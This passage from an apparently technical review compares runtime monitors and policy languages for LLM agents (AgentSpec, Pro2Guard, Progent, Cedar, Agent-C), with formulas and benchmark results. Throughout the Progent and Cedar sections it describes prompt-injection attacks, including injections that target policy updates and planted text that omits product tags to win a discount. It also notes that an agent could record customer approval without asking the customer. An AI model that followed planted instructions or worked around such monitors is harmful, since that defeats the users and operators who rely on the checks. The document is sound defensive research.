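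In driving, the rules o1 wrote prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. Its traffic-light rules specified the wrong behaviour and failed in two scenarios. Its rule for fog and rain limited speed only in the fast lane, so the car could still go too fast in other lanes. Its collision-avoidance rule passed but was crude. It made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

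### Overhead

AgentSpec takes 1.42 milliseconds on average to parse the rules. Checking the predicates takes 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.11 for the household robot. The code agent itself takes 25.4 seconds on average and the household robot takes 9.82, so users would not notice the checks.

These figures exclude the time taken by the response itself. Stopping is almost instant, but `user_inspection` lasts until the user answers, and `llm_self_examine` needs another call to the model. In the code test, the monitor would have paused for a person to inspect 79% of the agent's programs. A predicate that needs a network lookup would also be slower. Wang and colleagues give no timings for Apollo, where a delay could matter more.

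### Predicting violations with a Markov chain

The pouring rule does nothing until the robot is about to pour. Wang, Sun, Poskitt and Jiali Wei designed Pro2Guard, which they later renamed ProbGuard, to intervene earlier. The developer describes an unsafe state, and the monitor estimates how likely the agent is to reach it.

Suppose a robot must not stay out of the kitchen for longer than some time $T$ while the stove is on. The description uses three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. Each possible combination of true and false is one abstract state. Before deployment, the developer runs the agent repeatedly and counts how often it moves from one state to another. The estimated probability of moving from state $s_i$ to state $s_j$ is

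$$\hat{P}(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + k_i\,\alpha}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from $s_i$ to $s_j$, $n_i$ is the number of all moves from $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow it. Moves that make no sense get probability zero. Wang and Sun set $\alpha$ to 1, which gives a small probability to moves that are possible but never occurred in the sample. For example, if 5 of 18 moves from a state led towards danger and two states can follow it, the estimate is $(5+1)/(18+2) = 0.3$.

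These probabilities form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability $x_i$ of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s_i$. It is 1 if $s_i$ is itself unsafe and 0 if no unsafe state is reachable from $s_i$. Otherwise it is an average over the possible next states:

$$x_i = \sum_j \hat{P}(s_j \mid s_i)\, x_j$$

The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe, $1 - x_i$, falls below a threshold $\theta$. In one of Wang and Sun's examples, the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability of staying safe is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the model's prompt. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The model can ignore it. The monitor can also end the task instead of adding a warning.

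Wang and Sun tested both responses on SafeAgentBench with GPT-4o mini as the robot's model:

| Response | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevents 94% of the unsafe runs, but the robot completes only about one task in ten. When the two methods complete a similar share of tasks, warning the model is much safer than stopping. Warning completes 48% of tasks with 14% of runs unsafe, while stopping at a threshold of 0.3 completes 49% with 29% unsafe. This is encouraging for responses that return the problem to the model, such as AgentSpec's `llm_self_examine`. However, nobody was trying to mislead the model in this test, so the result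 may not carry over to prompt injection.

It is hard to tell whether Pro2Guard is safer than AgentSpec, because Wang and Sun give no rate of unsafe runs for AgentSpec on the same tasks. They do report that Pro2Guard used 12.05% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), because it ended unsafe runs early. The developer still has to define the unsafe states, the predicates and the possible moves, although Wang and Sun argue that their method removes the need for hand-written rules. The code that turns raw observations into abstract states took about 200 lines of Python for the robot and 250 for driving.

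For Apollo, Wang and Sun had to handle traffic laws that set deadlines. One law requires the car to stop within 10 seconds when there is a yellow light and a stop line ahead. They add to the state a countdown that starts when the car is required to stop and ends when it does. If the countdown runs out first, the chain enters a violation state, so the problem is again to determine whether the car will reach an unsafe state.

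The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven driving scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. But the longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised false alarms in 100% of the safe drives. The false alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and zero at 0.3, where the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. In one of the two collision scenarios, the car had 0.34 seconds to react. Apollo's control cycle takes 0.1 seconds, so a warning of 0.01 seconds is useless in practice, though it still counts towards the 100% detection rate.

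Wang and Sun also compare Pro2Guard with REDriver, an older method that uses raw units such as metres to measure how close a car is to breaking a law. At the threshold of 0.3, Pro2Guard warned earlier than REDriver's most sensitive setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. Wang and Sun give no false alarm rate for REDriver, so it is unclear which method is better overall.

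Wang and Sun based their estimates on chains learned from only 30 runs each. They calculate that 95% confidence that an estimate is within 0.1 of the truth would take between 185 and 1,016 runs in driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household robot. Even then, an error of 0.1 would be as large as the entire risk that a threshold of 0.9 allows. More runs also wouldn't help if the predicates leave out something important, such as an earlier action that affects what the robot will do next.

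The household test was favourable in another way, because Wang and Sun collected 30 runs of each task before monitoring it. A robot in someone's home will often receive requests it has no record of attempting. Wang and Sun do not update their chains once the agent is in use, and they leave this to future work.

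## Permission rules for single tool calls in Progent and Cedar

With Progent and Cedar, the monitor refuses any tool call that no rule permits, whereas AgentSpec allows an action unless a rule applies to it. Refusing calls by default follows the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. In both Progent and Cedar, a rule permits or forbids a call according to the tool's name and arguments.

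*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a language of this kind for LLM agents. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, created Cedar to control what people may do in ordinary software and now uses it for agents too.

### A complete Progent policy

A Progent rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, a fallback for blocked calls and a priority. In the notation that Shi and colleagues use, a policy for the transfers to Bob could look like this (the example is not one of their own):

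```
allow search_contacts
  when { true }
  fallback return "Not allowed."
  priority 1

allow transfer
  when { to in ["DE-111", "DE-222"] }
  fallback return "Not allowed."
  priority 1

forbid transfer
  when { not (to in ["DE-111", "DE-222"]) }
  fallback request user inspection
  priority 1
```

The two account numbers belong to the user's family. If the agent proposes a transfer to the son's account, the second rule allows it. If it picks the colleague's account, the third rule blocks the call and prompts the user. Without the first rule, the default would stop the agent from looking Bob up in the address book.

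Progent conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, match text against a pattern, read an array's elements or length, and combine tests with "and", "or" and "not". An auditor can therefore read the test in the rule itself, whereas in AgentSpec the test is in a Python function. But a Progent condition can test only the arguments of the current call.

Developers write the actual rules in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Progent uses JSON Schema, a standard for describing which JSON data is valid. The condition in the second rule would be roughly `{"to": {"enum": ["DE-111", "DE-222"]}}`. Model providers already use JSON for tool calls, so an existing library can check the calls.

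For each call, the monitor collects the rules for that tool and sorts them by priority, putting forbid rules before allow rules when priorities are equal. It then applies the first rule whose conditions hold, or blocks the call if there is none. Because only one rule ever takes effect, this avoids the ambiguity in AgentSpec about what happens when several rules fire at once.

The fallback can end the run, ask the user or return a message to the model. By default, Progent returns a message with the reason for the block and a request to try something else. Shi and colleagues tested this on a medical records agent, using attacks that planted misleading examples in its knowledge base to make it delete a database. A rule forbade the deletion tool, and every attack failed. The agent then rewrote its code with the correct function and carried on with the user's task.

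### Type errors and overlapping conditions

Progent has two tools that check rules before a run. One is a type checker, which reports conditions that make no sense for an argument's type, such as asking for the third element of a number.

The other tool looks for rules with overlapping conditions. It uses Z3, an SMT solver, which checks whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and other data can be true. For each pair of rules about the same agent tool, with conditions $e$ and $e'$, Z3 looks for arguments that satisfy $e \wedge e'$.

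Suppose the user adds a rule that forbids transfers of more than 300 dollars. Z3 then has to satisfy

$$\textit{to} \in \{\text{DE-111}, \text{DE-222}\} \;\wedge\; \textit{amount} > 300$$

It could answer with a transfer of 301 dollars to DE-111, so the rule's author gets a warning. If the two rules have equal priority, the monitor refuses this transfer. If the allow rule has higher priority, the new limit never applies to the family.

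An overlap isn't necessarily a mistake, since a limit has to overlap with whatever it limits. The rule's author still has to decide what was intended. Neither tool would detect a wrong account number in the list.

### Letting a language model write the rules

A developer can write one rule that forbids database deletion for all users, but can't know in advance whom a particular user will want to pay. Shi and colleagues therefore have a language model write extra rules for each task. The model writes the first rules from the list of tools and the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. The developer's general rules still apply, and the model can't change them.

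The initial rules often need to change during the run. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to send money to Apple, but the agent learns the account number only when it calls `get_recipient`. The rules should then be narrowed to allow payments only to that account. In another example, an agent collecting colleagues' hobbies from Slack, a workplace messaging service, finds a link to one colleague's blog, which it can't open unless the rules are widened to allow it.

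A developer can write a fixed rule for updating the permission rules, for example that any account returned by `get_recipient` becomes a permitted recipient. Otherwise, the model updates the rules in two steps. It first decides, without seeing a tool call's result, whether the call might require an update. If so, it reads the result and writes new rules.

One objection to the second step is that the result may contain an attacker's text. A planted message could ask the model to permit emails to any address, so the prompt injection would target the rules instead of the agent.

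The 2026 version of *Progent* answers this with a solver. Let $O(c)$ mean that the old rules permit call $c$, and $N(c)$ that the new ones do. The check amounts to asking whether there is a call for which

$$N(c) \wedge \neg O(c)$$

An update that only narrows the rules takes effect automatically. If the update would allow any tool call that the current rules block, it is an expansion and needs approval, normally from the user. Text planted by an attacker therefore can't give the agent a new permission unless someone approves it.

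This guarantee depends on the first set of rules. Suppose they allow transfers to any account, and planted text leads the model to restrict transfers to the attacker's account. Because this change narrows the rules, it takes effect without approval. The attacker gains no permission that the agent didn't already have, but the agent can no longer pay the right person. The guarantee also relies on users refusing bad expansions of the rules, and judging by Anthropic's figures on permission prompts, they often won't.

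### Results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues ran their main tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. An agent works on everyday tasks in four settings: banking, Slack, travel booking, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. The attacker puts instructions in the data that the tools return, such as an email. AgentDojo measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's task, and how often it completes the user's task with and without an attack. Researchers have since used the benchmark to test other rule languages, including Sapien.

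In the 2026 version, attack success fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% with Progent. The August 2024 release of GPT-4o served as both the agent and the writer of the rules. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the approval step contributed nothing to this result. A careful user might block more attacks.

Shi and colleagues left out two of the travel attacks, in which planted text recommends a different but genuine hotel. The user asked for a hotel booking, so no rule about tool calls would stop this. They call these attacks unrealistic because an attacker who controls the hotel's listing could change it directly. The argument is fair, but leaving the attacks out probably improved the score. The 2025 version included them and reported attack success of 2.2% overall and 5.7% in travel, the highest of the four settings.

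The 2025 version also compares Progent with simpler defences, again with GPT-4o:

| Defence | User's tasks completed, no attack | User's tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Repeat the user's request after each call | 83.5% | 67.4% | 25.9% |
| Put markers around tool results | 73.2% | 60.4% | 23.9% |
| Have a model choose the tools in advance | 66.0% | 61.7% | 8.4% |
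| Stop if a classifier detects an injection | 37.1% | 18.1% | 7.6% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 61.2% | 2.2% |

Progent lowered utility by about three points when there was no attack. Under attack it raised utility, because an agent that isn't following the attacker's instructions is more likely to finish the user's task. The comparison with choosing tools in advance shows why conditions on arguments are useful. Without them, a defence must either remove the transfer tool or allow transfers to anyone.

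The results depended heavily on which model wrote the rules. With GPT-4o, updating the rules during the run raised utility on the Slack tasks from 61.9% to 90.5% and cut attack success in banking from 9.7% to 2.8%. With Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model from Meta, it raised attack success from 0% to 35% on Slack and from 2% to 32% in banking, so planted text is a practical problem too.

Even GPT-4o was vulnerable to attacks aimed at the policy updates. Shi and colleagues added a sentence to the planted text asking for an update that would permit the tools the attack needed. Attack success in banking rose from 2.8% to 12.5%, though the overall rate rose only to 4.0%. For the 2026 version, they also used AgentVigil, a program that automatically searches for effective attacks, and again reported only marginal increases.

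All of these models are old now, and newer ones may resist injection better without any rules. Even in 2025, only 7.2% of the attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded without a defence. Progent still reduced that to just under 1%.

Having a model write the rules is also slow. In the 2025 tests, an average task took 13.25 seconds. The agent itself took 4.5 seconds, checking its calls took 0.002 seconds, and writing and updating the rules took almost all of the rest.

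### Cedar's permit and forbid policies

Cedar has no fallbacks or priorities. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a language that answers one question: may this principal perform this action on this resource? The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is the thing the request concerns. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example for an agent's refund tool, shown here with a shorter name for the resource:

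```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The policy permits a logged-in user named John to issue refunds below 500 dollars. `context` holds further data about the request, in this case the tool's arguments. A policy can also have an `unless` part for exceptions.

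This policy was supposed to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but it refuses a refund of exactly $500. A solver can't find this mistake from the policy alone, because the policy is internally consistent. Someone would also have to state the requirement formally.

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. It also denies any request that a forbid policy matches, even if a permit policy matches too, and the order of the policies doesn't matter. A security team can therefore set limits that other teams can't undo by adding permit policies. In Progent, however, an allow rule can override a forbid rule if it has a higher priority.

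### Why a solver can analyse every Cedar policy

Cutler and colleagues translate Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver. They say no earlier authorization language had a translation that is sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means the solver never misses a difference between two policies, completeness means every difference it reports is real, and decidability means it can always reach an answer, given enough time and memory.

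They achieved this largely by leaving features out of the language. Cedar has no general loops, so a policy can't go through a list item by item, but it can use built-in tests such as `containsAny`, which checks whether two sets share an element. A policy also can't change data or remember earlier requests, so each decision depends only on the request and the data supplied with it. Cedar allows multiplication only by a constant, and it matches text with simple wildcards, whereas Progent supports regular expressions.

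Type checking also simplifies the translation, which doesn't have to account for policies that fail because a value is missing or has the wrong type. Before the translation, a validator checks each policy against a schema that lists the actions, the kinds of users and resources, and their attributes. If an attribute may be missing, the policy must test for it before reading it, which is why the refund policy calls `hasTag` before `getTag`.

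Groups are harder to handle. A user can belong to a team that belongs to a larger team, but no team may contain itself. Stating this rule for every team at once would require a quantifier, and a solver may run forever on formulas with quantifiers. Cutler and colleagues instead write out the rule for each user and team in a finite set, which is enough because a policy without loops can refer to only a limited number of them.

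Cedar's developers modelled it in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used Lean to prove the main properties of the design. AWS runs a separate program written in Rust. The developers compare this program with the Lean model on many random inputs, which gives good evidence, but not proof, that the two agree. On the policies of their sample applications, the translation and the solver together took an average of 75.1 milliseconds per question.

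### An order of 73 limited-edition products

An exact translation lets a developer check what a policy change does before using it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an online shop whose agent can apply bulk discounts. The old policy permits a discount on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. In the new policy, this exception also requires the order to exceed 200 units.

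Let $n$ be the number of units, and let $L$ be true if the order includes a limited-edition product. Then

$$\text{old} = (n \ge 50) \wedge \neg L$$

$$\text{new} = (n \ge 50) \wedge \neg(L \wedge n > 200)$$

The solver looks for a request that the new policy permits and the old one denied, which means making $\text{new} \wedge \neg\,\text{old}$ true:

$$(n \ge 50) \wedge \neg(L \wedge n > 200) \wedge (n < 50 \vee L)$$

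The first part requires at least 50 units, so the last part can hold only if $L$ is true. The middle part then requires $n \le 200$. Any limited-edition order of 50 to 200 units is therefore a solution, such as AWS's example of 73.

The solver also searches for a request that the old policy permitted and the new one denies. No such request exists, because $L$ would have to be both true and false. Cedar's analysis tool reports that the new policy is "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the change didn't affect. Someone reading the change could easily have thought that the extra condition made the policy stricter.

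The same method finds permissions lost by accident. In Cutler and colleagues' example, a developer rewrites the policies of a to-do list application to stop interns from creating lists. The solver finds a case where the new policies also stop an intern from seeing his own lists, which the old policies allowed.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a similar check for CEL, Google's language for short conditions. The developer states a requirement that must always hold, rather than comparing two policies. In Google's example, the requirement is that no privileged program goes live without approval, and the solver returns a request that breaks it.

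### Cedar in Amazon's agent services

AWS applies Cedar to agents through Policy, a feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running them. Policy became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). According to the AgentCore documentation, Policy intercepts all agent traffic that passes through a gateway and evaluates each request before the tool runs. As with other gateways, actions that bypass the gateway are not checked.

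The principal is the logged-in user the agent acts for, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. When the agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out those that the policies would always deny.

Developers can write policies in Cedar or describe them in English and have a language model translate them. The service checks the result against a schema generated from the tool descriptions. A solver then checks for policies that permit everything or nothing. In one of AWS's examples, a policy requires a customer to be in both the Gold and the Platinum tier because the author wrote "and" instead of "or". The service also analyses all the policies together when a developer attaches them to a gateway. If one policy permits Gold customers' refunds below 100 dollars and another forbids their refunds below 500, the first can never have any effect, so the service rejects the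 set and reports why. Unlike in Progent, the language model translates policies before the run, so nothing the agent reads can influence them.

AWS points out that a policy can combine data from two sources. The customer's tier comes from the login token, which the model can't alter, while the tool call's arguments come from the model. Some conditions are therefore much safer than others. A limit on refunds holds even if the model supplies a false amount, because the tool pays out that same amount. But in AWS's discount policy, the model also supplies the types of product in the order. If planted text causes the model to omit "limited_edition", the policy permits the discount. To prevent this, the tool would have to look up the products itself.

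### "Only after the user has been identified"

Cedar can't express a stateful policy by itself, because it always gives the same decision for identical requests. Suppose a shop wants its agent to issue a refund only after the customer has passed an identity check. The agent asks to refund 100 dollars for an order, then checks the customer's identity, then makes the same request again. The monitor should refuse the first request and allow the second, but if both contain the same data, Cedar gives them the same decision.

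The request therefore has to include the missing fact. A developer could add a field and test it with a condition such as `context.identity_verified == true`. The model must not fill in this field, since it could be wrong or misled. Another program has to record that the identity check succeeded and pass this on. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (HKU SPACE, 2026) describes how AgentCore lets developers run their own code before or after each tool call. This code could keep the record or block the refund itself.

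The solver can still prove that the policy never permits a refund when the field is false. But the proof does not cover the code that sets the field. If that code marks a customer as identified after a failed check, or keeps the mark when a new customer takes over the session, the shop pays the wrong person even though the proof is valid.

In Progent, a developer could allow refunds only after an identity check by changing the rules during the run. The policy would start with no rule that allows refunds, and an update would add one when the check succeeds. The 2026 version would treat this update as an expansion of permissions that needs approval. The order requirement would then be in the code that performs the update, which Progent's tests for types and overlaps don't cover. Agent-C avoids this by letting a rule refer directly to earlier calls.

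## Agent-C and rules about the order of actions

A shop can write "refund only after an identity check" as a single rule in Agent-C. Adharsh Kamath and colleagues at the University of Illinois released the language in December 2025 and describe it in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. When a call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model write a different call, so the agent can often continue the task.

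### Five operators

Agent-C records each tool call as an event with four parts:

$$\tau[t] = (T_t, x_t, \sigma_t, y_t)$$

Here $T_t$ is the tool called at step $t$, $x_t$ is its arguments and $y_t$ is its result. The remaining part, $\sigma_t$, holds facts about the tools' data just before the call, such as who placed an order. Rules use five operators on these events:

| Operator | Requirement | Example |
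|---|---|---|
| `Before` | Every call to one tool follows a matching call to another | Open a file before reading it |
| `After` | A matching call to another tool follows every call to one tool | Close every file after opening it |
| `Seq` | The run includes a call to one tool and a later matching call to another | Use resource 123, then dispose of it |
| `Forall` | Every call to a tool meets a condition | Never delete `/root` |
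| `Exists` | At least one call to a tool meets a condition | Create resource 456 |

In full, the rule about reading files is:

```
Before(read(file=f1), True, open(file=f2), f1 == f2)
```

`True` means the rule applies to every file, and the last part requires both calls to name the same file. Someone writing this rule in AgentSpec would have to compare the file names inside a Python predicate.

An agent that never reads a file satisfies this rule, but a `Seq` rule fails unless both calls occur. Rule writers can combine the operators with "and", "or" and "not".

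The language is close to linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Kamath and colleagues compare it to a version of LTL that can also refer to data, such as file names. Agent-C has no operator for "the very next step", so a rule can require the agent to close a file eventually but can't require it to do so immediately. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) derives another agent language from LTL and uses one set of rules both to score finished runs and to check calls during a run.

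Sometimes a rule needs a fact that isn't in the trajectory. A shop may allow refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the agent may never have looked up how the customer paid. The tools' developers therefore supply read-only functions that retrieve such facts. The condition on refunds uses one of them (the two bars mean "or"):

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
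  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

A rule can also use the results of earlier calls, but not those of the call under review or later ones, because the monitor has to decide before the tool runs.

### Identifying the customer before reading an order

The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer, by email or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. Kamath and colleagues have a rule for reading an order after identification by email. In simplified form, with shorter names, it is:

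```
Before(read_order(id=o), True,
       f: find_user(email=any),
       output(f) != error && owner(o) == output(f) && exists(o))
```

Here `any` stands for any email address, `f` is a name for the earlier lookup, and `owner` and `exists` are read-only functions. The rule translates to this formula:

$$\forall t:\; T_t = \text{read order} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t' < t:\; T_{t'} = \text{find user} \,\wedge\, y_{t'} \neq \text{error} \,\wedge\, \text{owner}_t = y_{t'} \,\wedge\, \text{exists}_t$$

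In one test, a customer called Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera from order #W8855135. Suppose the model immediately proposes to read the order. This would be step 0 of the trajectory, so the formula requires a successful identification at some step $t' < 0$. No such step exists, so the call is non-compliant, even if the agent identifies her later.

The model then prompts her for her email address and generates a call to look her up. The rule doesn't restrict this call, so the tool runs at step 0 and returns her ID, shortened here to `sofia_li`. When the model again generates a call to read the order, that call would be step 1. The formula is satisfied with $t' = 0$ because the lookup succeeded, the order exists and its owner is `sofia_li`, so the call is compliant.

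If Sofia then asks about someone else's order, the lookup at step 0 still came first, but its result doesn't match the order's owner, so Agent-C blocks the call.

### How Agent-C replaces a call

For each proposed call $e$, Agent-C runs the read-only functions that the rules need and appends the call to the trajectory $\tau$. It translates the trajectory and the rules $\Psi$ into first-order logic, then asks the solver Z3 whether this formula can be true:

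$$[\![\tau :: e]\!] \,\wedge\, [\![\Psi]\!]$$

The formula leaves the steps after $e$ open, so the call is compliant if at least one continuation of the run would satisfy the rules. `After` rules need this leniency. When an agent opens a file, it hasn't closed the file yet but still can. If every continuation had to satisfy the rules, the agent could never open a file, because in some continuations it never closes it.

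The solver may take too long on a difficult formula, so Kamath and colleagues set a limit of two minutes. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver confirms that the formula can be true, so a timeout may block a permitted call but won't let a violation through.

Agent-C handles a rejected call differently depending on the model. With an open-weight model, which developers can run themselves, Agent-C controls how the call is generated. The model writes the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C erases it and has the model rewrite it. If the solver rejects the finished call, Agent-C erases everything back to the tool's name and the model starts again, with a penalty that discourages the same violation.

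Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose the probabilities this method needs, so for these models Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. With the erasing method, the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks and Agent-C discarded about 18 tokens per request, compared with 36.5% and 257 tokens when Agent-C resent the prompt.

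After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C inserts a call to `emit_error`, a tool that changes nothing and returns a message with possible reasons for the failure. The model receives this message at its next step, and the run continues. The message probably matters most for Claude, because Kamath and colleagues ran it at temperature zero, which makes its output nearly deterministic, so sending the same prompt again would tend to produce the same call.

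When the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, Agent-C adds an event that rules out any further calls and runs the solver again. If a file is still open, no continuation can close it, so the formula can't be true. Agent-C then ends the run with an error and returns no answer, but the file stays open. Agent-C therefore detects the violation of an `After` rule but doesn't prevent it, which fits Schneider's result that stopping a run can enforce only safety properties. An AgentSpec rule could close the file with `invoke_action`.

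### Tests in retail and airline customer service

*τ-Bench* is a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has to follow a company's written policy. It compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. Kamath and colleagues used its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and added 17 adversarial tasks for each setting. In these added tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a stranger's order.

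Conformance is the share of runs with no policy violation. Across three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, it averaged 37.79% with no guard, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. DynaGuard is a language model that reads the policy in English and judges each call.

The table gives results for the ordinary tasks. Utility here means the share of runs that complete the task without breaking the policy.

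| Model | Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
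| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

In the paper's abstract, overall utility rises from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Weighting the tasks in the table equally gives lower figures, with Claude rising from 66.1% to 69.3% and GPT-5 from 61.0% to 64.3%. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the gain is 3 to 5 points either way.

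Without a guard, 30% of Claude's runs on the airline tasks broke the policy. Agent-C eliminated these violations, but utility rose by only 1.5 points, so most of the runs it corrected apparently still failed. Errors in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the benchmark's maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 and now mark the original version as outdated.

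The benefit was clearer on the adversarial tasks. With no guard, Claude did what the attacker wanted in 5 of the 17 retail attacks (29%). In one attack, the customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account after paying by credit card, and Claude tried to send it even though its prompt included the policy against this. With Agent-C, no attack succeeded on any model.

Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guard. These times cover the whole conversation, and Kamath and colleagues don't report how much of it the solver took. Agent-C slowed the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, proportionally more: its retail tasks took 331 seconds instead of 149.

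### Rules written by Claude

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules, given the policy, the tool descriptions, the available read-only functions and a worked example. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, Claude's rules gave 100% conformance and 42.11% utility on the ordinary retail tasks, the same results as the hand-written rules.

Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct, but Claude's rule for reading a customer's profile looks weaker. The hand-written rule requires the profile to belong to the customer the agent has identified, while Claude's requires only that some lookup by email succeeded. Under Claude's rule, the agent could identify Sofia and then read another customer's profile.

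Claude also added six checks that require the agent to read the profile before making various changes, such as cancelling an order, but it joined them with "or". A `Before` check holds automatically if the agent never makes that change, so the combined rule can fail only if the agent makes all six kinds of change in one run. The test was unlikely to reveal either problem because it used only ordinary customers, who have little reason to ask for someone else's profile.

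### What 100% conformance covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never issues a call that makes the rules impossible to satisfy, and that every run that ends without an error complies with them. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so 100% conformance is mainly evidence that the software works as designed. The guarantee holds only for the rules as written and the data the tools return.

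The refund rule shows how a formula can differ from the policy. The policy allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the formula accepts any payment ID that contains the text "gift_card". If the customer invents a card number, Agent-C permits the call, and the shop has to rely on the refund tool to reject it.

The policy also requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" from the customer. Agent-C's rules cover tool calls, not conversation, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed` that records the customer's approval. But the model makes this call itself, so it can satisfy the rule without asking the customer.

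Agent-C's guarantee also assumes that the read-only functions return correct data and that no other program changes the data between the check and the action. If a warehouse ships an order just after Agent-C has checked that it is pending, the agent may still cancel it.

Even a perfect translation doesn't fix flaws in the policy. This shop identifies customers by email address, so anyone who knows Sofia's address can read her orders.

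### Was the comparison with AgentSpec fair?

Kamath and colleagues say they wrote the same policies in AgentSpec and had it reject every call that broke a rule, but they don't print these rules. They report that AgentSpec failed to enforce the limits on flight cancellations. In one retail attack, it also let an agent identify one customer and then try to read another customer's order.

They argue that monitors such as AgentSpec can't express conditions on the tools' data. But AgentSpec's predicates are Python functions, which can query a database. The following rule (not one of theirs) would have blocked the call:

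```
rule @identify_first
trigger get_order_details
check !customer_owns_order
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The predicate could look like this:

```python
def customer_owns_order(user_input, trajectory, call):
    owner = shop_database.owner_of(call.order_id)
    return any(step.tool == "find_user_id_by_email"
               and step.result == owner
               for step in trajectory)
```

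The results therefore don't show that AgentSpec can't express the policy. More likely, the baseline's predicates lacked some of the checks in the Agent-C rules. Any monitor that tests the right condition before every call can enforce a `Before` rule perfectly. Agent-C's advantage is that the ordering and matching are written in the rule, where an auditor can read them and a solver can use them.

Better rules may also explain part of the difference in utility. On retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, AgentSpec's utility was 29.4% and Agent-C's was 42.1%. Agent-C reached 36.5% without the erasing method, so erasing accounts for less than half of the gap. Kamath and colleagues left AgentSpec out of the tests on Claude and GPT-5 because it can't guarantee conformance, but it could still have matched Agent-C's utility on those models.

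### Checking a plan first with Soteria

Agent-C checks that a compliant continuation exists but doesn't give it to the model, so blocking a call can leave the agent stuck. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a complete plan, which is verified before any tool runs.

A plan is a graph of steps. Each step can call a tool, and conditions on the results determine which step comes next. Dafny, a program that checks proofs about software, tests whether every call meets its tool's requirements, whether the plan can get stuck and whether every path obeys the policy. If a check fails, the model receives an explanation and revises the plan, up to eight times in the main tests.

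Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy requires the agent to check first that the customer hasn't already flown any part of it:

$$\forall c: \text{Cancel} \;\; \exists c': \text{NoFlown} \;\; \big(c' \prec c \,\wedge\, c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \,\wedge\, c'.\text{result} = \text{true}\big)$$

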